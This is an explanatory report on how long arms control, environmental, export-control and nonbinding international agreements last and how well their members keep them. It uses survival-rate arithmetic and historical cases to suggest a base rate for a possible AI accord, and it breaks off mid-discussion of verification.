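# How Long International Agreements Last and How Well They Are Kept: Arms Control, Environmental, Export-Control and Nonbinding Arrangements Compared, with a Range for an AI Accord

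## What counts as survival or compliance, and how is a base rate worked out?

Governments make commitments to one another through treaties, which are binding under international law, and through other written understandings, which carry political weight but no legal force. They have used both to limit weapons, protect the environment and control trade in dangerous goods, and researchers now propose similar agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). AI agreements are too new to have a long record, so forecasters who want to estimate whether one would last and whether its members would keep it usually start from a base rate. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. These estimates assume that governments have already concluded an accord, and leave aside the odds that they will.

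The choice of class greatly affects the estimate. If one agreement in a hundred ends each year, a new accord drawn from that class has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years. If one in twenty ends each year, the chance is about 60%. People who write about AI agreements use very different precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both binding and both with inspectors, as the strongest precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. The proposal is also modeled on the NPT, but its other analogues are informal groups of exporting states, one of which no longer exists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys six arms control treaties alongside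 the Paris Agreement on climate and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a literature that also draws on civil aviation, financial standard-setters and the physics laboratory CERN.

One way to handle this is to consult several reference classes and then adjust. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* used five to estimate that governments would need around four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, to get from alarm about AI to a signed agreement. Survival and compliance need their own reference classes, and most of the candidates come from four types of agreement.

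### Four types that overlap

Arms control agreements limit which weapons states may have, how many, or who may have them at all. Most are legally binding treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 190. Agreements also differ in verification, which is how members or an outside body check compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the first level, an independent body has rights of access. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states consult one another without any binding mechanism. The fourth level has no oversight, and it includes nearly 40% of the agreements.

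Multilateral environmental agreements commit many states to protect something they share, such as the ozone layer or the climate. They are usually binding, but states often build them in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts in the emissions that destroy ozone, and the Montreal Protocol later added them. Anyone counting agreements has to decide whether to count that pair as one case or two. Obligations within a binding treaty can also vary in strictness. As Simmons (2010) points out in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a treaty can mix hard and soft law, with "must" in one clause and "should" in the next.

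In export-control groups, supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes the four main groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear goods, the Australia Group with materials for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime with missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms, along with goods that have both civilian and military uses.

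The remaining type, nonbinding arrangements or "soft law", is defined by its legal form, not its subject. It includes any declaration, code of conduct or set of guidelines that governments put in writing as a political commitment without taking on a legal obligation.

By that test, all four export-control groups also belong here. Bauer and Bromley's *The export control regimes* calls them informal agreements that run by consensus and bind their members politically but not legally. Members apply the rules through domestic law, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group explains of its own guidelines, so a company can face penalties at home for breaking a rule that its government had no international legal duty to adopt. The Zangger Committee is both an export-control body and a nonbinding one, and it exists to serve an arms control treaty, the NPT. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation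 Studies (2026), fifteen supplier states met between 1971 and 1974 to work out what the treaty's export clause covered, and decided that their decisions would not be legally binding. A forecaster who averages the four types of agreement will count such groups more than once unless each is assigned to only one type.

### Surviving, leaving, complying, making a difference

Formal survival means that an agreement is still legally or officially in force, whether or not it changes anyone's conduct. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, for example, stayed in place from 1978 to 1991 even though the group did not meet regularly. A count of formal survivors will therefore include some agreements whose main functions have stopped.

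A survival rate also depends on what counts as an ending. Some agreements expire on a date the members chose at the outset, some collapse, and some are replaced by a successor, as when New START superseded the US–Russian Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. Counting all three as endings shows how often agreements go out of force, but not how often cooperation fails. A forecaster should know which of the two they need to estimate.

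Withdrawal, or exit, means that one member leaves an agreement, which may continue without it. The NPT continued after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In a two-party treaty, however, one exit ends the agreement, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 applied the same rule to a larger group, so notice by any one member would terminate it for all. Exit can also be hard to distinguish from breach. Many NPT members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and some, as Finke notes, consider it in violation of the treaty, so one dataset can record the event as an exit and another as a breach.

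Compliance means that a member's conduct matches what the agreement requires. A state that promises to keep at most 100 missiles and keeps 90 complies. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adopts Oran Young's definition that a violation occurs when behaviour "departs significantly" from what the rule prescribes. "Significantly" is open to argument, since a report that arrives three months late and a secret weapons programme both depart from the rule, but to very different degrees. Simmons adds that agreements often permit several readings, that governments can be deliberately ambiguous, and that some try in good faith and fall short.

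An agreement is effective if it changes conduct or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives the standard illustration of how this differs from compliance. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect, at least on the official figures, but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. In the former Soviet states, pollution fell with output when the economy collapsed, which brought governments into compliance with environmental treaties they had done nothing to implement. A rule can also be effective when compliance is low. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one.

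A high compliance rate alone is weak evidence that an agreement works, partly because some commitments are easy to keep. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) raises this concern. Judging effectiveness requires estimating what states would have done without the agreement, and that estimate is always open to dispute, whereas survival and compliance leave records that people can count.

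### From a list of endings to a rate

The arithmetic for survival comes from engineers who study how long components last. Take an invented class of ten agreements. Four have ended, after 4, 6, 8 and 32 years. Six are still in force, at ages 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 40. One agreement in force for one year makes one agreement-year, so the class has 50 + 150 = 200 agreement-years behind it. The annual ending rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is

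h = endings / agreement-years = 4 / 200 = 0.02, or 2% a year.

If that rate is the same at every age, the chance that an agreement is still in force after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

At this rate, 90% of such agreements would survive five years, 82% ten years and 67% twenty years. Half would be gone after ln 2 / h, or about 35 years.

The six survivors are censored cases, meaning we know only that each will last at least as long as it already has. Leaving them out would make agreements look shorter-lived than they are. The four complete lifetimes average 12.5 years, which implies an ending rate of 8% a year and a ten-year survival chance of only 45%. Dividing endings by total time avoids this error because it includes the survivors' years so far without counting them as endings. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives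 this as the maximum likelihood estimate whether or not some cases are censored.

With only four endings, however, the estimate is imprecise. The handbook's 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 5.1% a year, which puts ten-year survival between 60% and 95%. Even this range is too narrow, because the method treats agreements as independent, and a war or a change of government in one large state can end several at once.

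The exponential model assumes a constant rate of endings. NIST's *Exponential* recommends it for the long middle part of a component's life, when neither early defects nor wear are a concern. Treaties may not fit that assumption, and the invented ones do not. In their first ten years, the ten agreements had three endings over 88 agreement-years, a rate of 3.4%. After year ten, they had one ending over 112 agreement-years, or 0.9%. The early rate gives a 71% chance of reaching ten years, compared with 82% from the overall rate, and seven of the ten did reach it. Where the rate changes with age, NIST suggests fitting a separate constant rate to each period. The early rate is the relevant one for a new accord, and a reference class with many long-lived agreements will make the accord's chances look too high.

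Suppose instead that none of the ten had ended in those 200 agreement-years. Division gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same error in surgeons who reported operations with no complications. Under its rule of three, if none of n patients has a bad outcome, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30. For agreements, n becomes T, the number of agreement-years. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no endings is exp(−hT), which falls to 5% when hT = −ln 0.05, or about 3. Any rate above 3/T would have produced at least one ending with more than 95% probability, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

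If no agreement fails in 200 agreement-years of observation (T = 200), the upper bound on the annual failure rate is 1.5%, so ten-year survival is at least 86%. With no failures among three agreements watched for ten years each, T is only 30, the bound is 10% a year, and ten-year survival could be as low as 37%.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. To get a single figure, a forecaster can add evidence from a broader class of agreements. The NIST handbook does this by counting earlier evidence as extra endings and extra years. If the broader class is counted as, say, two endings in 100 agreement-years, adding 200 agreement-years without an ending gives 2/300, or about 0.7% a year. The estimate depends on how much weight the broader class gets, which is a judgement.

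### Compliance depends on what one counts

The end of an agreement is a discrete event, but Simmons doubts that anyone can say what the denominator of a compliance "rate" should be for a treaty's standing rules. Compliance with court rulings is easier to measure because the rulings can be counted. In trade, Simmons later observed, governments apply their policies to thousands of products, and there is no obvious unit to count.

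Suppose the 40-year-old agreement in the invented class is a treaty with four commitments and 190 members, all of which joined at the start. Six members have broken it, each by violating the same commitment, a ban on a weapon, for five years.

| What one counts | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members that never violated | 184 of 190 | 97% |
| Member-years without a violation | 7,570 of 7,600 | 99.6% |
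| Commitments, counted member by member | 754 of 760 | 99.2% |
| Agreements never broken by anyone | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Every row describes the same conduct, so it would be accurate to report both 99.6% compliance and a violation of the treaty.

If six of a treaty's 190 members violate its ban on a weapon, the compliance rate is 97%. But if only 20 members ever had the means to build the weapon, the ban could restrain only those 20, and their compliance rate is 70%. The second figure may be more informative for an accord meant to restrain a few capable states. A treaty binds only states that have ratified it, so states that have only signed do not count in the denominator.

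The last row, the share of agreements ever broken, has a different flaw, which is that it makes large agreements look worse than small ones. If each member independently has a 1% chance of ever violating, the chance that at least one does is about 85% for a treaty with 190 members and about 2% for a treaty with two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes some proposals for a multilateral AI treaty and others for a bilateral one, which their supporters consider more feasible for now. This measure would rate the multilateral treaty much worse even if the members of both were equally trustworthy.

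All these shares count only the violations that somebody detected. Raustiala cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch figures to appear compliant, and for years the false figures were the record. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) describes some agreements with no monitoring provisions, some that rely on states' own reports and some that use inspectors, such as those the International Atomic Energy Agency sends under the NPT. Inspectors may deter cheating, but they also find more of it, so an agreement with strict verification can show more violations than an unmonitored one and still be better kept.

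## How often do international agreements of all kinds end or lose members?

States rarely withdraw from treaties. The widest count comes from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, a study of the multilateral treaties in the United Nations Treaty Series, the public registry of treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 of these treaties a total of 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Of the withdrawals, 572 were unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt counts these separately from coordinated withdrawals, such as the winding-up of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Unilateral exits ended about 0.8% of all memberships (572 / 74,255). In 222 cases the exit was the first from its treaty, so about one treaty in twelve lost at least one member this way.

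Neither figure is an annual rate, because some ratifications were decades old in 2010 and others were new. Suppose, for illustration, that the average ratification had been in force for 20 years. The treaties would then have accumulated about 1.5 million member-years, and the exit rate would be about 0.04% a year. At that rate, a treaty with 25 members would have about a 9% chance of losing at least one of them within ten years.

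The count misses states that stop complying without notifying the registry. It also ends in 2010, before the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris Agreement.

Exits may be rare partly because the remaining members cooperate less with a state that leaves. Schmidt compared the remaining members of a treaty that a state had left with similar states outside it. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties to which the departing state already belonged, while outsiders' behaviour did not change. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The effect was larger when a major power left. A government that thought an agreement threatened its security would probably still accept a loss of that size.

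### Leaving organizations, and threatening to

International organizations show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They included only formal organizations, which have a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* reports that the withdrawals affected 90 organizations, or 17% of the total, and that a country had about a 2% chance of leaving at least one organization in any given year.

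By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ran out. About half of the states that do leave come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and will leave again at the end of December 2026. Forecasters should therefore not count threats as exits or assume that exits are permanent. But the first US absence from UNESCO lasted about twenty years, and a state's eventual return may do little for members of an agreement that needed it in the meantime.

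Withdrawals have not become more common, even though the number of organizations has grown. The dataset relies mostly on news reports, where older or more obscure withdrawals are probably harder to find. That bias would make withdrawals appear to rise over time, so the finding that they have not risen is fairly convincing.

However, exits cluster. The Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in the late 1930s, and the Soviet bloc left several global bodies around 1950. An average of three or four exits a year is too high for quiet periods and too low for periods of geopolitical upheaval.

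### The American list of 66

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). Taken at face value, that is as many withdrawals as the entire world makes in almost nineteen years.

But most of the 66 would not count as formal withdrawals. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so no state can leave them. The memorandum, published in the Federal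 Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), therefore defines withdrawal from a UN entity as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits.

By the strict definition, the order adds perhaps as many exits as occur in one or two ordinary years. But the strict count leaves out any end to American support for the UN Population Fund, which could matter much more than leaving a study group on lead and zinc.

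Some of the announced exits may never happen, since most organizations impose a waiting period and governments sometimes change their minds. Others have gone ahead. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that the United States left the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, in January, and gave notice in September that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, which was not among the 66. The US exit from the UN climate convention, which was among the 66, is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

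The worldwide record is a poor guide to American behaviour. *ExitUS Dataset* (Heinkelmann-Wild) lists more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024 in which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organization, or about two a year. Its definition is broader than the one used to count the 387 withdrawals, so the two totals are not comparable. The American cases are spread across the whole period, and not all of them occurred under unilateralist presidents. Forecasts for an agreement that depends on American membership should start from a higher exit rate than the average for all states.

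Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, report that one in six withdrawals precedes the organization's death. In their survival models, a single exit did not raise the risk of death, but the risk grew with the share of members leaving. Organizations were more likely to survive when the dominant power in a region left, which Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to reforms by the remaining members and to the power's frequent return.

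When a powerful state leaves, others can also follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. The reassuring evidence comes from organizations that could continue without the state that left. If one side leaves an agreement between two rivals, there is no group of remaining members to reform it.

### How long binding agreements last

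The largest study of how long agreements themselves last, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, covers only the United States. It followed 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012 and counted each as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. The United States makes binding agreements either as treaties in the constitutional sense, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as executive agreements, which do not need that consent and usually rely on authority that Congress has granted the president in advance by ordinary legislation. Only 5% of the agreements in the study were treaties, and only 6% were multilateral.

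About 20% of the agreements ended over 129,518 yearly observations, which gives an annual ending rate of about 1.2%. By the survival formula, an agreement therefore has an 88% chance of lasting ten years. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. Calculating the rate from that average alone would leave out the censored cases, the 80% of agreements that had not ended, and give nearly 14% a year, more than ten times too high.

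Nyarko then compared treaties with executive agreements using a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature multiplies the rate at which agreements end, holding other features constant. Treaties lasted longer even with controls for subject, partner country, president and the balance of the Senate. In Nyarko's plot for a "typical" agreement, in this case a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, the cumulative hazard by the end of the roughly 30-year window was 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement.

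The 15% for treaties and 50% for executive agreements are cumulative hazards, which are sums of yearly ending rates. They are not the shares of agreements signed in 1982 that had broken down by 2012, although Nyarko's wording suggests this. They also describe one modelled agreement, not a group tracked from 1982. The share that has ended is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14%, for treaties and 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, for executive agreements. Nyarko's survival curves give almost the same figures, 0.14 and 0.40, which supports this reading.

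| Form of US agreement | Cumulative hazard over 30 years | Share ended by then | Annual ending rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.15 | 14% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Executive agreement | 0.5 | 39% | 1.7% | 85% |

Mistaking 0.5 for a share would put the ending rate of executive agreements at 2.3% a year and their ten-year survival at 79%.

Nyarko attributes the gap to the political effort needed to win two-thirds of the Senate, which leads presidents to seek that vote mainly for commitments they intend to keep. The gap was somewhat wider when the president had weak support in the Senate, as expected under this explanation, although Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. If this explanation is right, treaties last longer mostly because presidents use them for agreements that were likely to last anyway, and sending a half-hearted commitment to the Senate would not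 make it durable.

International law does not distinguish between treaties and executive agreements, and both bind the United States equally. The gap between them therefore reflects differences in domestic procedure. A nonbinding declaration belongs in neither group, so the comparison does not test soft law. Nyarko also counts expiry as an ending, as with START I, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2009.

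### Organizations that die or go dormant

More than a third of the international organizations in the standard dataset no longer exist, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note in their study of deadly withdrawals. A fuller count covers 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39%, no longer existed in 2015. That share spans two centuries and two world wars, so it is of little use for a ten-year forecast. For that purpose, the more useful figure is the 47 organizations that ended within ten years of their founding. All 561 were founded at least ten years before 2015, so the data cover the full first decade for each. Ten-year survival is therefore 1 − 47/561, or about 92%, which is close to the figure for US agreements.

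The 39% also includes organizations whose work continued elsewhere. Successors replaced 61 of the 218, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other bodies. A further 110, about 20% of all organizations founded in the period, were dissolved, fell into disuse or expired. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, when the Cold War order collapsed. Because the rate varied so much, a forecast based on the average may be wrong for the coming decade.

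Some international organizations also survive formally without doing their job. Julia Gray, a political scientist, classified international economic organizations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were "zombies" that kept operating but made no progress toward their mandates, and about 10% were essentially dead. So about 90% survived formally, but only about half did what they were set up to do.

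Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, now sorts organizations into four states (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) by comparing each one's meetings and activities with its own past. Gray warns against equating stagnation with failure, because an organization that keeps meeting preserves its legal authority and can revive when politics change. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. But an agreement that has to restrain its members continuously would have failed if it sat idle for eighteen years, even if it later revived.

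### Why the average is a weak guide

Most international agreements deal with routine matters. Nyarko's dataset includes many agreements on taxation, extradition, the return of stolen vehicles and similar subjects, where governments seldom have much to gain by breaking them. Multilateral treaties are also mostly routine. Of the 2,579 in Schmidt's data, 1,049 concern economic matters and only 244, or about 9%, concern security. The subjects overlap, so a treaty can appear in more than one row below.

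| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits as a share of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6% |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5% |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4% |
| All treaties | 2,579 | 222 | 8.6% |

The average for all treaties matches the environmental one, but it is more than twice the figure for security and less than half the figure for human rights. The low security figure does not show that security agreements are the least likely to end or lose members. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties, because the registry often does not show which side ended them, and many of the best-known arms control agreements were bilateral. Among organizations, those concerned with security were the most likely to end when replaced organizations were counted as surviving. Members of a multilateral security treaty seldom leave one at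 a time, but security organizations often end when the rivalry or alliance behind them changes.

Even the security row is too broad to predict how an arms control agreement would fare. The exit Schmidt examined most closely was France's 1966 departure from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces, which is little help in judging whether states will keep to limits on their own weapons.

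## How long do arms control agreements last, and how often are they broken?

Six treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited the two countries' nuclear missiles and warheads or their defences against them. All six have ended. The last, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes in its yearbook (SIPRI 2026) that the framework for controlling strategic nuclear arms, those with the range to reach the other side's homeland, has collapsed.

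| Treaty | What it limited | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Strategic missile launchers | Oct 1972 – Oct 1977 | 5.0 | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against strategic missiles | Oct 1972 – Jun 2002 | 29.7 | US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Jun 1988 – Aug 2019 | 31.2 | US withdrew |
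| START I | Strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Dec 1994 – Dec 2009 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | Deployed strategic warheads | Jun 2003 – Feb 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Feb 2011 – Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Expired |

Together the treaties were in force for about 104 agreement-years. Six endings in that time give an annual ending rate of 5.8%, nearly five times the rate in Nyarko's data on US agreements of all kinds. At that rate, the survival formula gives a new treaty of this class a 56% chance of lasting ten years. Because there were only six endings, the 95% interval is wide, from about 2.1% to 12.6% a year, which puts ten-year survival between 28% and 81%.

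These treaties did not end at the constant rate that the formula assumes. Four of them had an end date in the text. The Interim Agreement had a term of five years and START I a term of fifteen, and both ran their full term. New START had a term of ten years plus one permitted extension of five, which the two governments used in 2021. SORT would have expired at the end of 2012, but New START replaced it almost two years early. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, and each lasted about thirty years before the United States withdrew. Neither government left any of the six treaties before the treaty was 29 years old. For the fixed-term treaties, the expiry date in the text would have been the best forecast.

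### What to count as an ending

In the 56% ten-year survival estimate, SORT's replacement by a stricter treaty counts the same as the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Counting only the two withdrawals cuts the annual rate to 1.9% and raises ten-year survival to 82%. But this leaves out the expiry of New START, after which no treaty limited the American or Russian arsenal.

A middle course counts an ending only if no successor took effect within two years. That excludes SORT and START I. New START followed START I after fourteen months, and both sides agreed to keep observing the old terms in the meantime. Four endings remain, which gives a rate of 3.9% a year and ten-year survival of 68%. This is probably the most useful of the three figures for judging whether limits will still be in place.

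A treaty can also stop working before its formal end date. New START's on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the treaty's inspections and notifications, as the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2026) notes. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. New START was therefore nearly dormant for its last three years, although the limits may still have restrained both sides. Moving its end date to 2023 changes the annual rate only slightly, to 6.0%.

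The record is better if the six treaties are taken as a series, because at least one was in force at all times from October 1972 to February 2026, a run of 53 years. However, no treaty in force limited strategic offensive weapons from October 1977 to December 1994. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and Presidents Carter and Reagan promised only not to undercut its limits.

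### The accords that are still there

Washington and Moscow also made less ambitious agreements, and these have lasted much better. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, a doctoral dissertation, lists several of them:

- the Hotline Agreement of 1963, which set up a direct line between the two capitals
- the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, on preventing accidental nuclear war
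- the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, with rules for ships and aircraft that meet each other
- the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement of 1973, a promise to consult in a crisis
- the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which cap the size of underground explosions and took effect in 1990
- the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989, on forces operating near one another

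None of the seven had ended when Nelson counted in 2013. If all are still in force, they add about 336 agreement-years and no endings. The combined class then has six endings in about 439 agreement-years, a rate of 1.4% a year, and ten-year survival rises from 56% to 87%.

| Agreements and endings counted | Endings | Agreement-years | Annual rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
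| Six treaties, every ending | 6 | 104 | 5.8% | 56% |
| Six treaties, endings without a successor | 4 | 104 | 3.9% | 68% |
| Six treaties, withdrawals only | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | 82% |
| Six treaties and seven modest accords, every ending | 6 | 439 | 1.4% | 87% |

The 87% is an average of two quite different groups, the strategic treaties and the seven modest accords. None of the modest accords limits how many weapons either side may own, and a government gives up very little by keeping a telephone line open. Forecasters should use the strategic treaties for an accord that caps something valuable and the modest accords for a crisis hotline.

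The same split appears in the rest of Nelson's dataset, which covers 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010, all involving the United States. Thirty-five produced an agreement, and 30 of those took effect. By 2013 six had ended, and the INF Treaty and New START have ended since. These eight include all six strategic treaties. The other two, neither of which broke down, are COCOM, the Western embargo group that the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced, and the Lisbon Protocol, under which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

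Some arms control treaties still exist but have lost major members, so counting them as intact overstates how well they have lasted. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, still formally exists, but Russia left it in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended it. Both the United States and Russia have left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly over each other's territory.

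### Bans with many members

None of the large multilateral bans has ended. The NPT has been in force since 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) since 1975, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) since 1997 and the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines since 1999. Together they have lasted about 166 agreement-years. By the rule of three, their annual rate of ending is probably below 1.8%, which implies ten-year survival of at least 83%. Adding four older bans from Nelson's list, on nuclear tests above ground, weapons of mass destruction in space, nuclear weapons on the seabed and environmental warfare, brings the total to about 391 agreement-years. That lowers the upper bound on the annual rate to about 0.8% and raises the lower bound on ten-year survival to 93%.

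These treaties are famous partly because they lasted. Older attempts did worse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice.

Few members leave, either. Only North Korea left the NPT between 1970 and 2025. If the treaty's 190 or so members had belonged for 40 years on average, that is one exit in 7,600 member-years, or 0.013% a year. This is about a third of the rough 0.04% that Schmidt's count implies for multilateral treaties in general. But North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, which the treaty exists to prevent.

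The landmine treaty shows how quickly such a record can change. At the end of 2024 it had about 165 members, and none had ever left. Average membership was about 23 years, which made about 3,800 member-years without an exit. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.08% a year for the exit rate. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, citing the threat from Russia, and by February 2026 all five had left. That is 3% of the membership in about a year, nearly forty times the upper bound.

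The calculation failed because it treated the members as independent. All five states that left border Russia, and the defence ministers of four of them had recommended leaving in a joint statement. Three other members share a land border with Russia. One of them, Ukraine, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal. Most of the remaining members give up little under the ban because they expect no invasion. The five that left were 3% of all members but over 60% of the eight bordering Russia, which had the most reason to want the weapon back.

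### Limits between rivals

Two researchers have each used qualitative comparative analysis to look for features that make arms control agreements last. The technique records whether each of a few conditions is present in each case, then searches for combinations that consistently go with an outcome. It suits sets of twenty or thirty cases, which are too few for most statistical models, but its results depend heavily on how the researcher scores each case.

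*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) covers 22 agreements between rivals that set legally binding limits on non-nuclear forces, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. It scores each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long the agreement lasted, whether it is still being carried out, and whether its parties went to war and why. Thirteen count as full successes, five as partial successes and four as failures.

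Lippert tested four conditions: a great-power rivalry, national limits (numerical limits on a state's forces across its whole territory), a demilitarised area, and delegation, meaning that an outside body helps carry out the agreement. Two combinations tended to lead to failure. The first was a demilitarised area without the other three conditions, which describes only Finland's treaties with Soviet Russia in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1940. The second was a great-power rivalry and national limits without delegation or a demilitarised area, which describes the London Naval Treaties, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty.

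These four agreements between great powers failed to different degrees. On a scale where 1 is full success, both naval agreements score 0, the CFE Treaty 0.4 and the INF Treaty 0.6. Lippert reports the strength of the great-power pathway as a consistency of 0.75, which is in effect the average distance of these four scores from full success. The "failures" therefore include the INF Treaty, which removed a whole class of missiles and lasted 31 years. Sorting Lippert's scores by just two of the conditions shows the pattern more clearly.

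| Agreements in Lippert's set | Number | Full success | Partial | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivals, with national limits | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Great-power rivals, without national limits | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| No great-power rivalry | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Great powers have kept agreements that demilitarised the Åland Islands and Spitsbergen for about a century, so rivalry does not by itself mean an agreement will fail. Agreements that set national limits between rivals have a weaker record. Two of eight fully succeeded, and both were unusual. One is the group of settlements after the Second World War, whose success Lippert attributes mostly to causes other than arms control. The other is the 1990 treaty on German unification, which limited the forces of only one country. No agreement in which great powers accepted limits on each other fully succeeded.

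The sample is small and the scores are one researcher's judgement. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine have identical conditions, yet the first two count as successes and the third collapsed into full-scale war. Four of the thirteen successes are no longer in force, so success here does not mean formal survival. In a longer list of 29 European agreements, Lippert records ten as still in force.

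### Does verification help an agreement last?

Budlong's (2021) master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, applied the technique to nuclear agreements and found, surprisingly, that those without verification tended to last longer. It starts from 48 agreements that the political scientist Sarah Kreps had compiled and keeps the 29 that took effect, 17 of which have no verification provisions. The analysis linked long life with having at least one nuclear-armed member, and also with having a body to settle disputes or having no verification.

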